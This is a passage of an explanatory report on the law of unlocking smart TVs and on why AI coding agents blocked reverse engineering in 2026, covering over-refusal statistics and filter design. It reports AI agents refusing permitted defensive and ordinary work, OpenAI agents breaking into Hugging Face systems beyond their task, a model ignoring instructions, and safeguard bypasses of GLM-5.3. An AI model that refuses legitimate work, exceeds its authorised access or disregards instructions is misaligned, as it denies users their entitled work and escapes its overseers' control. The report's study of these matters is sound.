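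A separate part of section 1201 forbids supplying any technology, product or service that is primarily designed to defeat an access control, has little other commercial purpose, or is marketed for that use.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the head of the Copyright Office, exempts particular uses from the ban on circumventing access controls. These exemptions do not cover the separate ban on circumvention tools, so an owner may be allowed to unlock a television even though nobody may lawfully give them the program to do it. Permanent exceptions in the statute partly address this by letting people develop tools for interoperability and security testing.

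A rights holder who sues can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Criminal penalties apply only to people who act wilfully and for commercial or private financial gain.

### The television and research exemptions

Smart televisions first got an exemption in 2015, after the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, asked for one. The Librarian extended the exemption to streaming sticks and boxes in 2021. The current version dates from October 2024 and lasts until October 2027.

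The exemption's conditions appear in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*. The owner must be unlocking the set for the "sole purpose" of making lawfully obtained applications work with the television's own programs, and not to gain unauthorised access to other copyrighted works. The rules for similar devices differ in one respect that matters a great deal to anyone who wants to remove advertisements.

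| Device | Making other applications work | Removing software | Express condition against unauthorised access to other works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and tablets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smart televisions and streaming devices | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Voice assistants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Routers | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |

The exemption for good-faith security research covers work on any type of lawfully acquired device, or on a computer system whose owner or operator has agreed to the work. The researcher must act solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a setting designed to avoid harm. They must use the results mainly to make that class of device or its users safer, and must not handle the results in a way that helps anyone infringe copyright. Someone who meets every condition can still be liable under other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act,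 the main federal law against hacking.

Both exemptions look likely to be renewed. On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The renewals would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

### Whether removing advertisements is interoperability

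The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks the television exemption already covers removing unwanted software. In its *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026), the EFF told the Copyright Office that owners unlock their sets to remove bloatware and block updates that add more, because bloatware takes up storage, wastes energy and slows the set down. A summary by the law firm Finnegan lists removing applications as a permitted purpose for smart televisions as well as phones.

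The rule's wording counts against owners who want to delete advertising programs. It mentions removal for phones and voice assistants but not for televisions, and a court could easily take that omission as deliberate. The statute's exception for reverse engineering also defines interoperability as the ability of programs to exchange information and use it, and deleting an advertising program does not help programs do that. But this definition applies only to that exception, so a court would not have to use it when reading the television exemption.

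An owner who replaces the home screen has a stronger case than one who only deletes software, because the new launcher is an application that has to work with the television's operating system. The advertisements disappear once the old home screen is no longer in use. The word "sole" is still a problem. If the owner unlocked the television to get rid of advertisements, a maker could argue that running another launcher was only a means to that end.

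*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Office is considering ten classes for new or expanded exemptions, one of which is unlocking smart televisions to remove ACR software. Supporters of that request apparently did not want to rely on the existing wording. Even if the request succeeds, the exemption may not cover removing a sponsored banner from the home screen, because such banners can appear without ACR.

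The exemption for repairing consumer devices also does little to help owners who want to remove advertisements. It covers restoring a device to its original specifications, including any authorised changes to them, and a television that shows the advertisements its maker intended already meets those specifications.

### What rights holders fear

Film and software companies have mostly argued that unlocked televisions lead to piracy, because owners will install unapproved apps to watch films they have not paid for. The risk is real, since the locks that keep an owner out of the operating system can also protect the video passing through it. But when opponents raised it in 2021, the Copyright Office replied, as it had in 2015, that nobody had submitted "actual evidence" that unlocking made unauthorised access easier, according to TorrentFreak's *US Copyright Office Expands Jailbreaking Exemption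 to Roku and Apple TV*.

Evidence can change the outcome. Gayed reports that in 2026 opponents of the medical repair exemption submitted sworn declarations from device executives and argued that makers license their servicing software separately from the machines. The Office decided this was enough to reopen the question.

Television makers could also argue that they would lose advertising income, but that argument does not fit section 1201 well. The Librarian must consider how circumvention affects the market for copyrighted works, and a maker that loses advertising income has not obviously lost software sales. The makers have not yet had to make this argument about ACR removal. Supporters' comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March.

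Owners' groups reply that the alternatives to unlocking are poor. The EFF notes that some makers' developer modes expire periodically and allow less customisation. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026) cites Vizio, which ships its SmartCast television platform locked and has resisted appeals to open it.

### European law and contracts

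Under the European Union's Software Directive, adopted in 1991 and reissued in 2009, copying or altering a program generally requires the rights holder's permission, and decompiling involves both. Article 6 allows decompiling without permission when it is indispensable for making an independently created program work with others. The person must have a right to use the program, must not already have ready access to the information, and must decompile only the parts they need. They may not use what they learn for other purposes or to write a substantially similar program.

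Article 5 sets looser conditions for studying a program as it runs than Article 6 sets for decompiling it. A lawful user may observe, study and test the program to work out the ideas behind it, as long as they are using it in ways they are entitled to. Article 8 voids any contract term that takes away either right, so a television maker cannot use a "no reverse engineering" clause in its licence to stop an owner from decompiling within Article 6 or studying the set as it runs.

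Correcting errors is a third ground. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Top System* (2021) that a lawful purchaser may decompile software to correct errors that affect how it operates, and does not have to meet the interoperability conditions to do so. The case concerned a Belgian public body that had decompiled a program to switch off a faulty function. A contract may regulate how errors are corrected, for instance by making the supplier responsible, but may not rule out correction altogether.

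American law is more willing to enforce contract terms that ban reverse engineering. In 2003 a federal appeals court enforced a licence with such a ban, even though copyright law might have allowed the work, and another did much the same in 2005 in a case involving the games company Blizzard. It is open to argument whether pressing "accept" while setting up a television counts as agreeing to such a term. If it does, an owner who breaks the term mainly risks being sued for damages, and the maker would struggle to show much loss from one household.

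Two newer EU laws give owners some control without requiring them to decompile software. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected products obtain data generated by their use. Its recitals exclude data generated when a product plays or displays content, so a maker could argue that viewing records fall outside the Act. The EU's general data protection law separately entitles people to a copy of their personal data. The Right to Repair Directive, which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, restricts contract terms and software that obstruct the repair of certain products, including televisions, unless the maker has a legitimate reason. It does not create a right to modify a working television.

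### Switching off an app

Gathin's clean-up is the easiest case because using Xiaomi's own developer setting as intended is probably not circumvention. If it is not, section 1201 does not apply, and it does not matter that the television exemption does not mention removing software.

European law supports the same conclusion. Disabling a component does not require decompiling it and leaves the maker's code on the set unchanged. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against Sony in a case about cheating software for its PlayStation Portable console. It held that the Software Directive does not protect the variable data a program keeps in memory while it runs, if altering that data leaves the code unchanged. Disabling a television app is not quite the same, but the ruling suggests that someone can change what a program does without infringing its copyright.

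A maker's contract terms might still forbid owners from interfering with its advertising. In both the United States and Europe, whether the maker could enforce such a ban would depend on its exact wording and on consumer law.

### Reading the software to see what it reports

log4j's kind of work is harder to place. If an owner can get the software as an ordinary file with no protection, section 1201 is again irrelevant. Decompiling still makes copies, but courts have held that reverse engineering is fair use if properly done, as Digital Law Online, a treatise on software law, explains. The leading cases involved companies seeking compatibility, though an owner investigating surveillance has at least as sympathetic a reason.

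Encrypted firmware is different, because decrypting it is circumvention. The television exemption only helps people who are trying to run an application. The research exemption requires a search for a security flaw, and a television that sends data about its viewers by design does not clearly have one. An owner who wants to know whether the ACR switch works has a better argument, since a privacy control that fails is at least a defect.

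Section 1201 also has a permanent exception for protecting personal information, but it is narrow. It lets a person disable a program's ability to collect information about their online activities, but only if the program does so without conspicuous notice and without giving the person a way to prevent it. A maker that offers an ACR switch can argue that it has provided a way to prevent collection. The owner could answer that the switch does not work, but the Northeastern University measurements of encrypted traffic could not prove that. The circumvention must also have no effect beyond identifying and disabling the collection. Root access would be hard to fit within that limit because it opens up the whole system.

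In the EU, an owner may record the set's network traffic and study how it behaves, even if the licence forbids it. The exception for interoperability does not cover decompiling the set's software purely to expose tracking. *Top System* might allow decompiling to fix an opt-out that fails, because that is arguably an error, but it gives much less support to an owner who objects to tracking that works as intended.

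### Gaining root access to install other software

In the United States, the television exemption covers an owner who gains root access only to install a lawful media player, and not to pirate films. The permanent exception for reverse engineering may also apply. The Copyright Office used to maintain that this exception did not cover a consumer's own circumvention, but it later corrected that position, according to the technology policy blog Project DISCO. The legal scholar Perzanowski has argued that narrow wording and mistaken rulings left the DMCA's protections for interoperability largely ineffective, so an owner would be wise to rely on the television exemption first.

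A person who publishes an exploit for a popular model may be supplying a forbidden tool, even if every owner who uses it is within the exemption. The publisher could rely on the permanent exceptions if the tool was necessary for interoperability and did not lead to infringement. It is also unclear how far someone else may unlock a television for its owner. The exemption for vehicle data expressly covers people acting on an owner's behalf, but the television exemption has no such wording.

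For locks on programs, the Software Directive requires EU countries to act against people who distribute, or possess for commercial purposes, tools whose sole intended purpose is to break those locks. It does not itself ban an owner from breaking them at home. Separate EU rules do ban breaking the locks on films, and national laws vary. Installing an independent program is fairly safe under the Directive. Rewriting the maker's own firmware to remove advertisements is more doubtful, because altering a program generally needs permission.

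### Lawful work that an AI company may refuse

An exemption protects an owner from one kind of legal claim, but none of these rules requires anyone to help the owner or provide a particular tool. An AI company can therefore set narrower terms than the law does. Anthropic, for example, allows only approved organisations to do exploit development, while the television exemption does not exclude individuals.

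A company also has some legal reason for caution, because the ban on supplying tools extends to services. A general-purpose coding agent probably passes all three tests, since it has many other uses and nobody sells it for unlocking televisions. An exploit that the agent writes for one model is closer to what Congress meant to ban, and the company could conceivably count as its provider. No court appears to have decided this question. Whether the user is acting lawfully also depends on which country they are in and what they plan to do once they control the set, and the company can hardly check either.

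## Why the tools blocked this work

Three people offered explanations for the blocks that differed mainly on motive. Koebler thought that AI companies were protecting other companies. Tarun Gogineni, the OpenAI engineer, called the blocks mostly accidents. Matt Brown, a penetration tester who uses AI to analyse devices, thought that AI companies were under pressure not to help criminal hackers and had made their filters strict, according to *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*. Nobody outside the companies can observe their motives, but each explanation also implies something about when the blocks should have begun, which work they should have affected, what the written rules should contain and whether the companies would back down.

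### The three explanations

Koebler argues that the changes show "big AI corporations will protect other big corporations" when customers get around the limits hardware makers put on devices. Koebler also objects that AI companies scraped the internet to build their models, then stopped people from using those models to free their own gadgets. AI companies might avoid offending rights holders even without a secret agreement between OpenAI and Samsung, because they sell to large businesses and have fought copyright cases of their own. Blake connects Anthropic's rule on games with its September 2025 copyright settlement, which included a $1.5 billion payment.

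Gogineni blamed "difficult decision boundaries". A filter has to put every request on one side of a line, and a lot of reverse engineering falls close to that line, so some errors will happen even if everyone at OpenAI wants the work to go through. The line is hard to draw even for experts. For a benchmark of 430 security tasks, *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) had three security experts rate, on a four-point scale, how far a program demonstrating each flaw would take someone towards a working attack. The experts had years of experience and detailed guidelines, but any two of them gave the same score in only 52.5% of comparisons. In 17.6% of comparisons, one expert put the request on the safe side of the study's line and the other put it on the risky side.

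Brown said that every block on reverse engineering he had seen matched the "cyber" category. The companies' own documents support his explanation. Anthropic describes a safety margin that blocks requests the company would rather allow, and OpenAI wrote that it prioritized catching dangerous exchanges. If Brown is right, the filters were working as intended when they stopped hobbyists, because the companies had accepted such blocks in advance.

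| | Koebler: protecting other companies | Gogineni: accidents at the boundary | Brown: strict filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Blocks begin once people attack other companies' products in large numbers | Blocks appear whenever people work near the line | Blocks begin with the filters and increase as models get better at hacking |
| Work blocked | Other companies' products, especially where they lose money | A mixture, with inconsistent results | Anything that resembles hacking, including work on the user's own code |
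| Written rules | A new rule about devices or intellectual property | Rules that allow the work | Rules that admit to blocking harmless work |
| Reversals | Few, and mostly after bad publicity | Quick, once somebody reviews the case | Partial, and mainly for approved users |

### The dates

Both companies' filters were catching harmless work by April, six months before Gathin's television went viral, and security researchers were not the only people affected. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark that sets AI agents a series of research problems, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook the agent's own working files for untrusted code that needed a malware check that month, and refused to edit them. In June Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company recognised its newest model would initially block some benign requests. *Permission Denied*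 (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) notes that by August Anthropic's default was to have Claude Opus 4.8 answer requests that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 had flagged.

Blocking also seems to have increased from one generation of models to the next. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, on offensive security tasks. In one setting, six of them refused no more than 5% of the time, and the two Claude models never refused. GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time. OpenAI had rerouted flagged Codex requests to that model in February.

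By September, before the October complaints, the results for Claude looked very different. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look for vulnerabilities, reports that Anthropic's safeguards refused at some point in 24 of 96 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 (25.0%) and in 42 of 99 with Claude Opus 5 (42.4%). There were no such refusals in 276 runs with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Anthropic would probably defend some of its refusals, because it intends to block some kinds of vulnerability finding. The OpenAI models ran in an agent called OpenCode, so their lack of refusals may not apply to Codex. The two Claude models ran the same benchmark in the same agent, and refusals were more common with the newer one.

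OpenAI also tightened its safeguards shortly before those complaints. In August it wrote that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and that it had increased testing of its safeguards. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around the rules on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also wrote in a safety overview that it had trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use work from accounts it considered higher risk.

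This policy change came a few weeks before the first reported ban, and its stated reason was hacking. It might have affected people like log4j in particular, because the model could have started refusing milder requests from an account once a few flags had marked it as risky. No one has shown that this happened to any of the people who complained.

The first reported ban came on 12 October, five days before Gathin posted, so Gathin's television cannot have caused it. Koebler's explanation could still be right if Reverse Engineer Anything (REA) was the trigger, because the tool had begun to spread about a week earlier and the banned user had been trying it. But REA would have produced a wave of complaints even if OpenAI had changed nothing. If a filter has always blocked some share of decompiling and thousands of people suddenly start decompiling, many more people will be blocked and complain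 in the same month.

The complaints about Claude on 21 October are harder to explain this way, since users described work that Claude had previously allowed. Parreno (2026), in *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations*, reports that Anthropic had announced a new safety check in which Claude assesses each instruction. Anthropic cited cyber-attacks, and Parreno took the check to cover copyright as well. If Anthropic introduced the check that month, it might explain the sudden change, though it would still be mainly a measure against hacking.

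### Whose interests the blocks served

A company that wanted to please television makers would have started by blocking ad removal, which costs the makers money directly. CleanYourTV, a popular public project that worked with both companies' agents, was the obvious target. Koebler does report that people hit guardrails while trying to remove surveillance ads, and Blake mentions refusals over junkware on smart TVs. But neither gives an individual case, so it is hard to tell whether the filters reacted to ad removal or to another step, such as decompiling.

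The filters also flagged people's own work, including security reviews of their own code. Refusing these requests protected no other company and, if anything, hurt small software companies that were trying to secure their products. These cases are strong evidence against Koebler's explanation, and they are what Gogineni and Brown would both expect.

The labels also suggest that the tools blocked this work over concerns about hacking rather than for commercial reasons. Brown's blocks fell under "cyber", and OpenAI cited "Cyber Abuse" to log4j. Anthropic said openly that its rule on games was about intellectual property, so it would be strange, though possible, for it to hide a commercial motive behind a hacking label here.

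That rule remains the best evidence for Koebler's argument, because Anthropic quietly restricted its customers for the benefit of rights holders. But not all of the beneficiaries were large corporations. Tom's Hardware reports that scammers had been threatening to turn game developers' demos into complete games before the developers could finish and release them. That threat is worse for a small studio than for a big publisher.

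A user also found the games rule within days, because users can read the instructions that Claude Code receives. Nobody has reported finding a similar instruction about televisions, firmware or appliances. This is moderately good evidence that Claude Code had no such instruction, but a company could change a classifier on its own servers without leaving users anything to find.

No published report describes a request from Samsung, Xiaomi or another television maker to stop this work. A private request might never become public, but so far there is no direct evidence that AI companies acted on behalf of television makers.

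The reversals are harder to interpret. OpenAI restored log4j's account after 11 days and called the ban incorrect, which fits Gogineni's explanation. Anthropic loosened its games rule within about a week. But both companies had received bad publicity by then, so Koebler could reply that they changed course only to avoid embarrassment. The warning a Codex user reported on 2 November came a week after Gogineni wrote that the problem was being fixed. That fits Brown's explanation a little better, because an engineer may be able to correct a simple fault in a week, while a strict setting stays until someone decides to accept more risk.

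### "No prohibition"

Gogineni's claim that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex is true of the written rules. But in the spring, months before Gogineni's post, OpenAI had promised approved users fewer refusals when they reverse engineered compiled programs, so it already knew that its filters blocked some of this work. It had designed that remedy for security professionals.

Even without approval, a user who asked Codex to decompile a television app might well succeed. But most owners who were refused would not have known that they could apply for approval.

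Whether the blocks were "mostly accidental", as Gogineni said, depends on which ones he meant. OpenAI could foresee that its filters would refuse some unapproved users who were decompiling software, so those refusals were not accidents in the ordinary sense. It is much less likely that OpenAI meant to close the account of someone studying their own television, or to warn a developer for checking their own code. The Codex complaints that October were mainly about bans and restrictions, and Gogineni's statement is fairly plausible as an answer to those.

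Anthropic made no comparable statement about reverse engineering. The closest is its published description of Fable 5, which supports Brown. Anthropic wrote there that if the classifiers block work on its benign list, such as malware reverse engineering, the blocks are "likely to be false positives as part of the safety margin". Most of the dated complaints concerned Opus 5.5, a later model, and nobody outside the company knows whether its margin is narrower. But the description shows that Anthropic would knowingly block harmless work of this kind.

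### Why reading firmware looks like an attack

A television owner who wants to know what the set reports about them has to find the software that listens, watches and sends data, including the code that opens the microphone. They also need to know which servers the set contacts, how it encrypts what it sends and what stops outsiders from reading it. An attacker who wanted to turn the same model into a listening device would need all of this too. The two may do exactly the same work up to that point. The owner then writes up the findings or switches something off, while the attacker uses the access to get into other people's sets.

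A coding agent can make this work look more like an attack. The owner may have asked only why the television keeps showing dog food commercials, but the agent might investigate by looking for stored passwords or a way past a login. A filter that checks the agent's steps covers those actions as well as the question.

The vocabulary of this work also overlaps with that of prohibited uses. Anthropic prohibits developing or modifying spyware, evading security software and tampering with logs, among other uses. People who suspect their televisions of spying often write about spyware, and a classifier could flag a request to disable the component that records what a household watches as an attempt to disable a monitoring system.

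Knowing who owns the television would settle many of these cases, but the filter cannot determine that. OpenAI wrote that it needed more confidence about who was using a model, which systems they were targeting and whether they had permission before it could widen access. An identity check establishes only who the user is, so it would confirm log4j's name but not who owned the television.

### Few attackers among many users

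Even an accurate filter will mostly flag innocent people if attackers are rare. The figures below are invented because neither company has published real ones.

Suppose 200 of 1,000,000 coding sessions are abusive, and the filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| Invented example | Abusive | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |
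| Flagged | 198 | 4,999 | 5,197 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 994,801 | 994,803 |

Of the 5,197 flagged sessions, 4,999 are innocent, or about 96%. The filter wrongly flags only one innocent session in 200, but there are so many innocent sessions that the wrongful flags far outnumber the 198 correct ones. To get the innocent share down to half, the company would have to cut the rate of wrongful flags from 0.5% to about 0.02%, or one innocent session in 5,000, while still catching as many attackers.

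A company could also loosen its filter. Suppose a looser setting catches 90% of the abusive sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. About 4,000 fewer innocent sessions are flagged, and 18 more abusive ones get through. Whether this is an improvement depends on what those 18 people do. The looser filter looks better if they were going to deface a few websites, but if one of them was going to shut down a hospital, most people would choose the stricter filter, and so would any company that expects to be blamed.

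This arithmetic applies to single flags, and a company would normally want more than one before it closed an account. But wrongful flags tend to recur, because someone who spends a week decompiling a television sends similar requests all week, and whatever set off the filter on Monday will probably set it off again on Tuesday. Three in a row are therefore more likely than the one chance in eight million that a 0.5% rate would imply if flags were random. Counting flags could then make one harmless project look like a pattern of abuse. This may be how a company that permits reverse engineering ends up banning people for it, although OpenAI has not said what went wrong in log4j's case.

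### Studies of wrongful refusals

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate security work, though not work on televisions. It used 2,390 legitimate requests that students had typed during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting answers too vague to be useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

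The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of other requests. They did worst on some of the most important defensive work, refusing 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware. They refused no requests about reading logs.

When the researchers tried to predict refusals from keywords and claims of permission alone, they did little better than chance. They did much better with a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning. The models had apparently learned to avoid subject matter close to hacking, which is where defenders have to work.

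Saying that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned their permission or defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed those statements, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because attackers make them too. An owner might expect that saying "this is my own television" would make a refusal less likely.

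These models were old by the autumn of 2026, and the refusals came from the models themselves, not a separate classifier. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how Codex or Claude Code behaved in October, but the problem remained.

Saebo and colleagues published results for ten newer models in November. For each flaw in their benchmark, an agent had to find and explain the flaw, write a small program to demonstrate it, and write a working attack. The researchers counted every explanation as safe and every attack as risky, and used the experts' ratings to classify each demonstration as one or the other.

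Five of the seven closed-weight models (those that only their developers can run or license) refused every risky request and between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The other two helped with some risky requests but were poor at telling a low-risk demonstration from a high-risk one. Three open-weight models rarely refused anything.

The results help distinguish Gogineni's explanation from Brown's. If the blocks were only accidents at a difficult boundary, the models should make errors in both directions, answering some dangerous requests and refusing some harmless ones. The two more permissive closed models roughly did this. The other five refused every risky request and up to 62% of the safe ones, which does not happen by chance. Their developers most likely made them refuse many safe requests so that no dangerous ones would get through, as Brown described.

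The two explanations still overlap. A company with a strict filter can foresee how much harmless work it will block, but not whose, so each case surprises both the user and the engineer who has to answer the complaint. Strict filters block harmless work because it is hard to distinguish from dangerous work. If the two looked clearly different, a company could block all the dangerous requests and hardly affect anyone else.

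### The evidence for caution

Brown said the filters erred on the strict side. Whether they were too strict depends partly on what the models could do without them, and by the end of 2026 the models could do a great deal.

Evaluators treat reverse engineering itself as an attacker's skill. In April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave GPT-5.5 a reverse-engineering task that could take a human expert about 12 hours. The model finished in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, according to Digital Today. That speed helps both owners studying their own televisions and attackers looking for a way into large numbers of them.

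The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

The strongest results came on 1 December. The institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with proper defences and no planted way in, to see whether a model could find its own route. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew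 through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

The test conditions favoured the models, because no security team was watching the network and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. The AI Security Institute had also disabled the filters. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models behave with safeguards on, as they are for the public.

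The tests are therefore a good argument for having filters, but a poor guide to how strict they should be. They show what an attacker might get from an unfiltered model, but not how many attackers the filters stop, or how many they would still stop if the companies let more people decompile their televisions. The results also came too late to explain the October blocks, although OpenAI already had similar worries in August from its own tests.

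Saebo and colleagues gave the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash demonstrations of flaws and asked it to turn them into working attacks. With the demonstrations that experts had rated most dangerous, it succeeded in 26 of 27 tasks, up from 15 without them. This is some evidence that refusing to write such demonstrations denies attackers something useful. Most television owners want something closer to an explanation of what a piece of code does, and refusing that probably denies attackers much less.

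An incident that summer shows the harm that can follow when AI agents do too much or refuse too much. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in an internal security evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing them. When Hugging Face asked leading AI agents to help with its defence, they refused some of the critical work, and the company turned to open-weight models to finish it.

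## What the blocks changed for owners, researchers and manufacturers

Some people who had been reverse engineering their devices responded to the blocks by turning to open-weight models, as Hugging Face had in July. The developers of these models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without an account that the developer could close. Koebler reported in November that people doing this work were leaving the big companies' models, and expected future work to rely on models that people run themselves. Nobody seems to have counted how many people switched.

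### Brown's propane tank

The case of Matt Brown, the penetration tester who blamed the blocks on strict filters, is the best described. He is buying hardware to run models himself because the big companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model", according to *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*. Anthropic's rule on games had changed in this way for people using Claude Code with Opus 5.5, whereas a downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it.

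Brown recently used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to examine a gas monitor on his propane tank and found hidden Bluetooth commands. The published account does not explain what the commands do or whether Codex or Claude Code would have refused the job. A professional can evidently do useful work on a device with an open-weight model. This is only mildly encouraging for television owners, because a television contains far more software than a tank monitor and few owners are professional device testers.

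### Hardware, cost and skill

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld its parameters for two weeks because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the model's minimum size at 217 GB and calls the hardware hurdle "brutal". Most of the model has to fit in memory to run at a useful speed, and an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 GB.

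People disagree about how bad this is. One commenter on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) worried that anyone without a large server would be helpless in an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Another replied that four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, could run the previous model, GLM-5.2, and that this "does not cost a fortune". That may be true for a company, but four such machines cost far more than most televisions.

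Owners can also rent open-weight models from the many companies that host them and charge by use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used outside hosts for its own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimates that a long simulated attack, at the developers' advertised prices, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On shorter tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

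Renting removes the hardware problem, but the host sees the data and can change its terms, which is some of what Brown wanted to escape. The owner also has to choose a host, connect the model to a coding agent and judge whether its answers are right. The agent may already be familiar. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3, running inside Claude Code, ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of difficult programming projects.

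Koebler expects the blocks to shut out ordinary people, who could benefit most. That seems right for someone like Gathin's parents. Much of CleanYourTV's appeal was that an owner could paste in one prompt and approve a connection.

### The gap in ability

The leading closed models were still better at hacking than open models in the autumn of 2026, but the gap varied by task. AISI found that on 70 short tasks, including reverse engineering, GLM-5.2 roughly matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to keep an attack going through many steps, it was nearly seven months behind. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

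CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the government later put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, and gives results from Irregular and Anthropic. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own figures.

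| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Finding flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| Z.ai | Exploiting flaws | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| Anthropic | Building working attacks | 12% of attempts | 14% of attempts (Mythos) |
| Irregular | Attacks with many stages | 3 of 13 scenarios | 9 of 10 scenarios (GPT-6 Astra) |

Irregular gave the two models different sets of scenarios, so its row is only a rough comparison. Still, the open-weight model did about as well as the other model at finding flaws and much worse at long attacks. Working out what a television's software does is closer to finding flaws. A model a few months behind the leading ones is probably good enough for much of that work, since people were already cleaning televisions with the models available in late August.

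Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to. The test didn't involve televisions, but an owner who tells an agent to leave certain components alone is relying on it to follow that instruction.

### Whom the filters stop

If attackers can use an open-weight model, filters on Codex and Claude Code may mostly burden honest owners. Tim Becker made a similar argument about Claude Code in April, and it became stronger as open-weight models improved. By June, security researchers were worried that GLM-5.2 was making hacking much cheaper, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

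GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks that Irregular set it. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had trained it to reject malicious requests and added systems to screen and monitor its use, but critics replied that such protections are hard to enforce once people can download and alter a model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

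The best-documented harm to an honest user is still the Hugging Face case. To reconstruct the break-in, the company had to give a model the attackers' real commands, and the hosted models' filters blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines over more than 17,000 recorded events and finished in hours work that usually takes days. The case is much weaker evidence that filters send attackers elsewhere, because the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, not criminals avoiding a filter. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

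One argument for the filters is that a company hosting a model can watch for abuse, repair its safeguards and close accounts. AISI notes that developers permanently lose these options once they publish a model's parameters. Another argument is that filters make misuse harder. Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models.

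The gap in ability also gives defenders time. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before similarly capable open-weight models arrived. This is good evidence that delay helps defenders, although the benefit came from withholding a whole model rather than filtering requests to a public one.

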